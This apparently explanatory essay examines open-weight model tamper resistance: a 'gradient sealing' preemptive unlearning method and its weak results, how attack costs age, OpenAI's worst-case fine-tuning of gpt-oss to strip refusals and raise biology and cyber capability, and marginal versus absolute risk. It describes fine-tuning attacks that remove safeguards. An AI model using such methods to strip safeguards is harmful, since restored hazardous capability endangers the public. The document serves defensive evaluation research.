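Some researchers now want fixes that make a subject hard to teach, even to a model that never knew it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this preemptive unlearning in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. They first tested four ordinary unlearning methods on a small Qwen model that had never read about 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors. The model's scores for reproducing facts about these authors differed by method, but fine-tuning raised them all substantially. With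 RMU, the score rose from 0.032 to 0.257. A low score at release therefore doesn't mean the model will be slow to learn.

Their own method works on gates, units inside each layer that control how much of a signal passes through. A gate takes a number $u$ and applies a function $\phi$ to it. During fine-tuning, the correction to the weights that feed the gate is

$$c\,\phi'(u)\,h$$

Here $h$ is the input to that part of the layer, $c$ is the combined contribution of the rest of the network, and $\phi'(u)$ is the slope of the function. In these models the slope is 0.5 when $u$ is 0 but only about −0.0004 when $u$ is −10. If hazardous text always pushed $u$ far below zero, training on it would hardly change those weights.

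The developer briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on sample text from the forbidden subject and notes which gates' inputs rise the most. He then trains the original model to keep those inputs below a negative threshold $\tau$ on forbidden text, by penalizing $\max(0, u - \tau)^2$ for each input $u$. Two more terms in the loss suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ability.

On a Llama model with one billion parameters, this defense reduced the highest extraction score during the attack from 50.1% to 27.9%, counting only versions of the model that stayed useful. The extraction score measures how well a model reproduces the forbidden answers. Harmless fine-tuning worked about as well with the defense as without it on the three models checked, so the defense doesn't simply slow all learning.

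How strong a defense looks can depend on when during the attack it is measured. The attack on Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model, lasted ten passes through the data. When the defender had practiced on exactly the data that the attacker would use, the defended model scored 45.1% after five passes, compared with 90.9% for the undefended model. But its highest score over the whole attack was 96.1%, compared with 98.5%, so the defense had delayed the learning without preventing it. When the attacker used different questions about the same authors, which is more realistic, the defended model scored 92.9% after five passes, slightly worse than the 90.9% with no defense.

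The test on hazardous knowledge used Zephyr-7B and at most 150 training updates. After 125 updates, the model with sealed gates scored 34.1% on WMDP biology, the RMU model 34.8% and the original 65.4%. Łucki and colleagues had raised an RMU version of Zephyr-7B to 61.6% with only ten harmless examples. The 125 updates left the RMU model far below that score, so the sealed gates' small advantage in this test may not mean they are harder to undo.

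Li, Wang and colleagues define success as the failure of every attack in a stated class, but their main tests use only standard fine-tuning. On TOFU, they chose the attack's learning rate on the undefended model and used it against all the defenses, while a real attacker would adjust it for the model being attacked. The term "sealed" also overstates the change inside the model. The average slope of the selected gates fell by only about 24% on the text used for the defense and 23% on the attacker's text. Most of the path for learning was still open, so it isn't surprising that training could still overcome the defense. The work is a useful early attempt to prevent future learning, but it doesn't yet show that a developer could rely on the method when publishing a capable model.

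### Why a dollar figure ages

Even an accurate estimate of the recovery cost can become outdated quickly, because computing gets cheaper and training methods get more efficient. A developer who publishes a model today can't recall it in three years, when the same attack may cost a fraction as much.

Skill is becoming a weaker barrier too. Noam Schwartz, the head of Alice, told WXXI News that stripping a model of its safeguards used to take a senior data scientist, but now anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can do it. AI agents may also reduce the skill needed for harder attacks. The forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that once a model can do the engineering needed to defeat a safeguard, tamper resistance depends largely on how much the attacker must pay. An attacker could then use one open-weight model to help restore another's capabilities.

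The cost of restoring a filtered model also overstates what most attackers would have to pay, because only one person has to pay it. If somebody spent $5,000 restoring the model and posted the result online, others could download it. People have already shared thousands of altered models on Hugging Face this way. A recovery cost therefore protects best when the restored weights stay private, so a developer should ask whether anyone is likely to pay it and share the result.

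A report that gives the price of an attack should also give the raw quantities behind it. Maiwald and colleagues report the number of computing operations, then convert it to dollars at $4 per H100 hour and 34% hardware utilization, so a later reader can redo the calculation with current prices. Reporting the number of tokens, the data source and the date of the best attack would help for the same reason.

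### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI studied the risk from an attacker who puts great effort into modifying them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) begins by criticizing earlier developers for mostly reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. That test covers only the released version of a model, which an attacker can change.

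The imagined attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and has a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers simulated this attacker using the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI's reinforcement-learning methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts until its refusal rate was close to 0%. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including WMDP questions and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted mistakes. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, with access to a command line.

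They compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, whose refusals they had removed for the biology tests, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability. In biology, a model with "High" capability can give novices meaningful help that lets them create known biological threats.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two were about equal on average. The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but on several tests its lead was small or within the margin of error. The training hardly helped in cybersecurity, and every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints. The researchers attributed this to general weaknesses, such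 as poor use of time and tools, which training on more hacking puzzles was unlikely to fix.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even this fine-tuning hadn't brought the model to High capability in either field. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The study judges the release by the worst behavior that a strong attacker could produce, so it has no separate measure of residual knowledge. If fine-tuning brings out a dangerous answer, it makes no difference to the victim whether the answer was already in the weights or came from the new data. Testing behavior after fine-tuning also covers abilities such as planning and tool use, which a list of remembered facts would miss. This method can't show how cheaply a weaker attacker could get the same result. Wallace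 and colleagues say that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so someone with far less than a million dollars could probably have achieved much of it.

The researchers also tested whether reducing the training data had helped. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss. When gpt-oss and o4-mini were given the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did no worse in biology, even though o4-mini had similar general ability and no such reduction in its data. A developer evidently can't expect much from halving the training data on a subject. The comparison doesn't show what the filtered documents would have added, and the researchers acknowledge that training on them might have produced further gains.

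Other limits could have led OpenAI to underestimate the worst case. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the hacking data contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. An attacker who downloads the same weights today can use better methods than OpenAI had in 2025.

### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI gave extra weight to the comparison with other open-weight models because it couldn't intervene after release. If $H(M)$ is the worst harm that an attacker could get from model $M$, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of open-weight models already available, the two kinds of risk are

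$$\text{absolute} = H(M), \qquad \text{marginal} = H(M) - \max_{N \in \mathcal{O}} H(N)$$

A dangerous model poses no marginal risk if an equally dangerous one is already freely available. Likewise, removing virology knowledge from a new model prevents little harm if people can get the same help from an older one.

OpenAI judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small. It fine-tuned only its own model, so its comparison probably understated what other open-weight models could do and overstated the marginal risk, which errs on the side of caution. But both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did significantly better than those models on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which experts wrote from protocols that were not online. This is arguably the most relevant of the biology tests, because a model can't have memorized the protocols. It therefore seems fairer to call the marginal risk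 small than to say there was none.

If each release is judged only by its marginal risk, many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a scale where 80 is dangerous, and each new release scores 3 points higher than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet the seventh release scores 81. Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem and recommended considering absolute risk as well. They expected that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach High capability, and that releasing them safely would then probably require new methods.

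The marginal comparison therefore needs to be paired with a limit on absolute risk, and developers need to test for both with altered versions of their models, which few do. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation approaches they checked for, and most met none.
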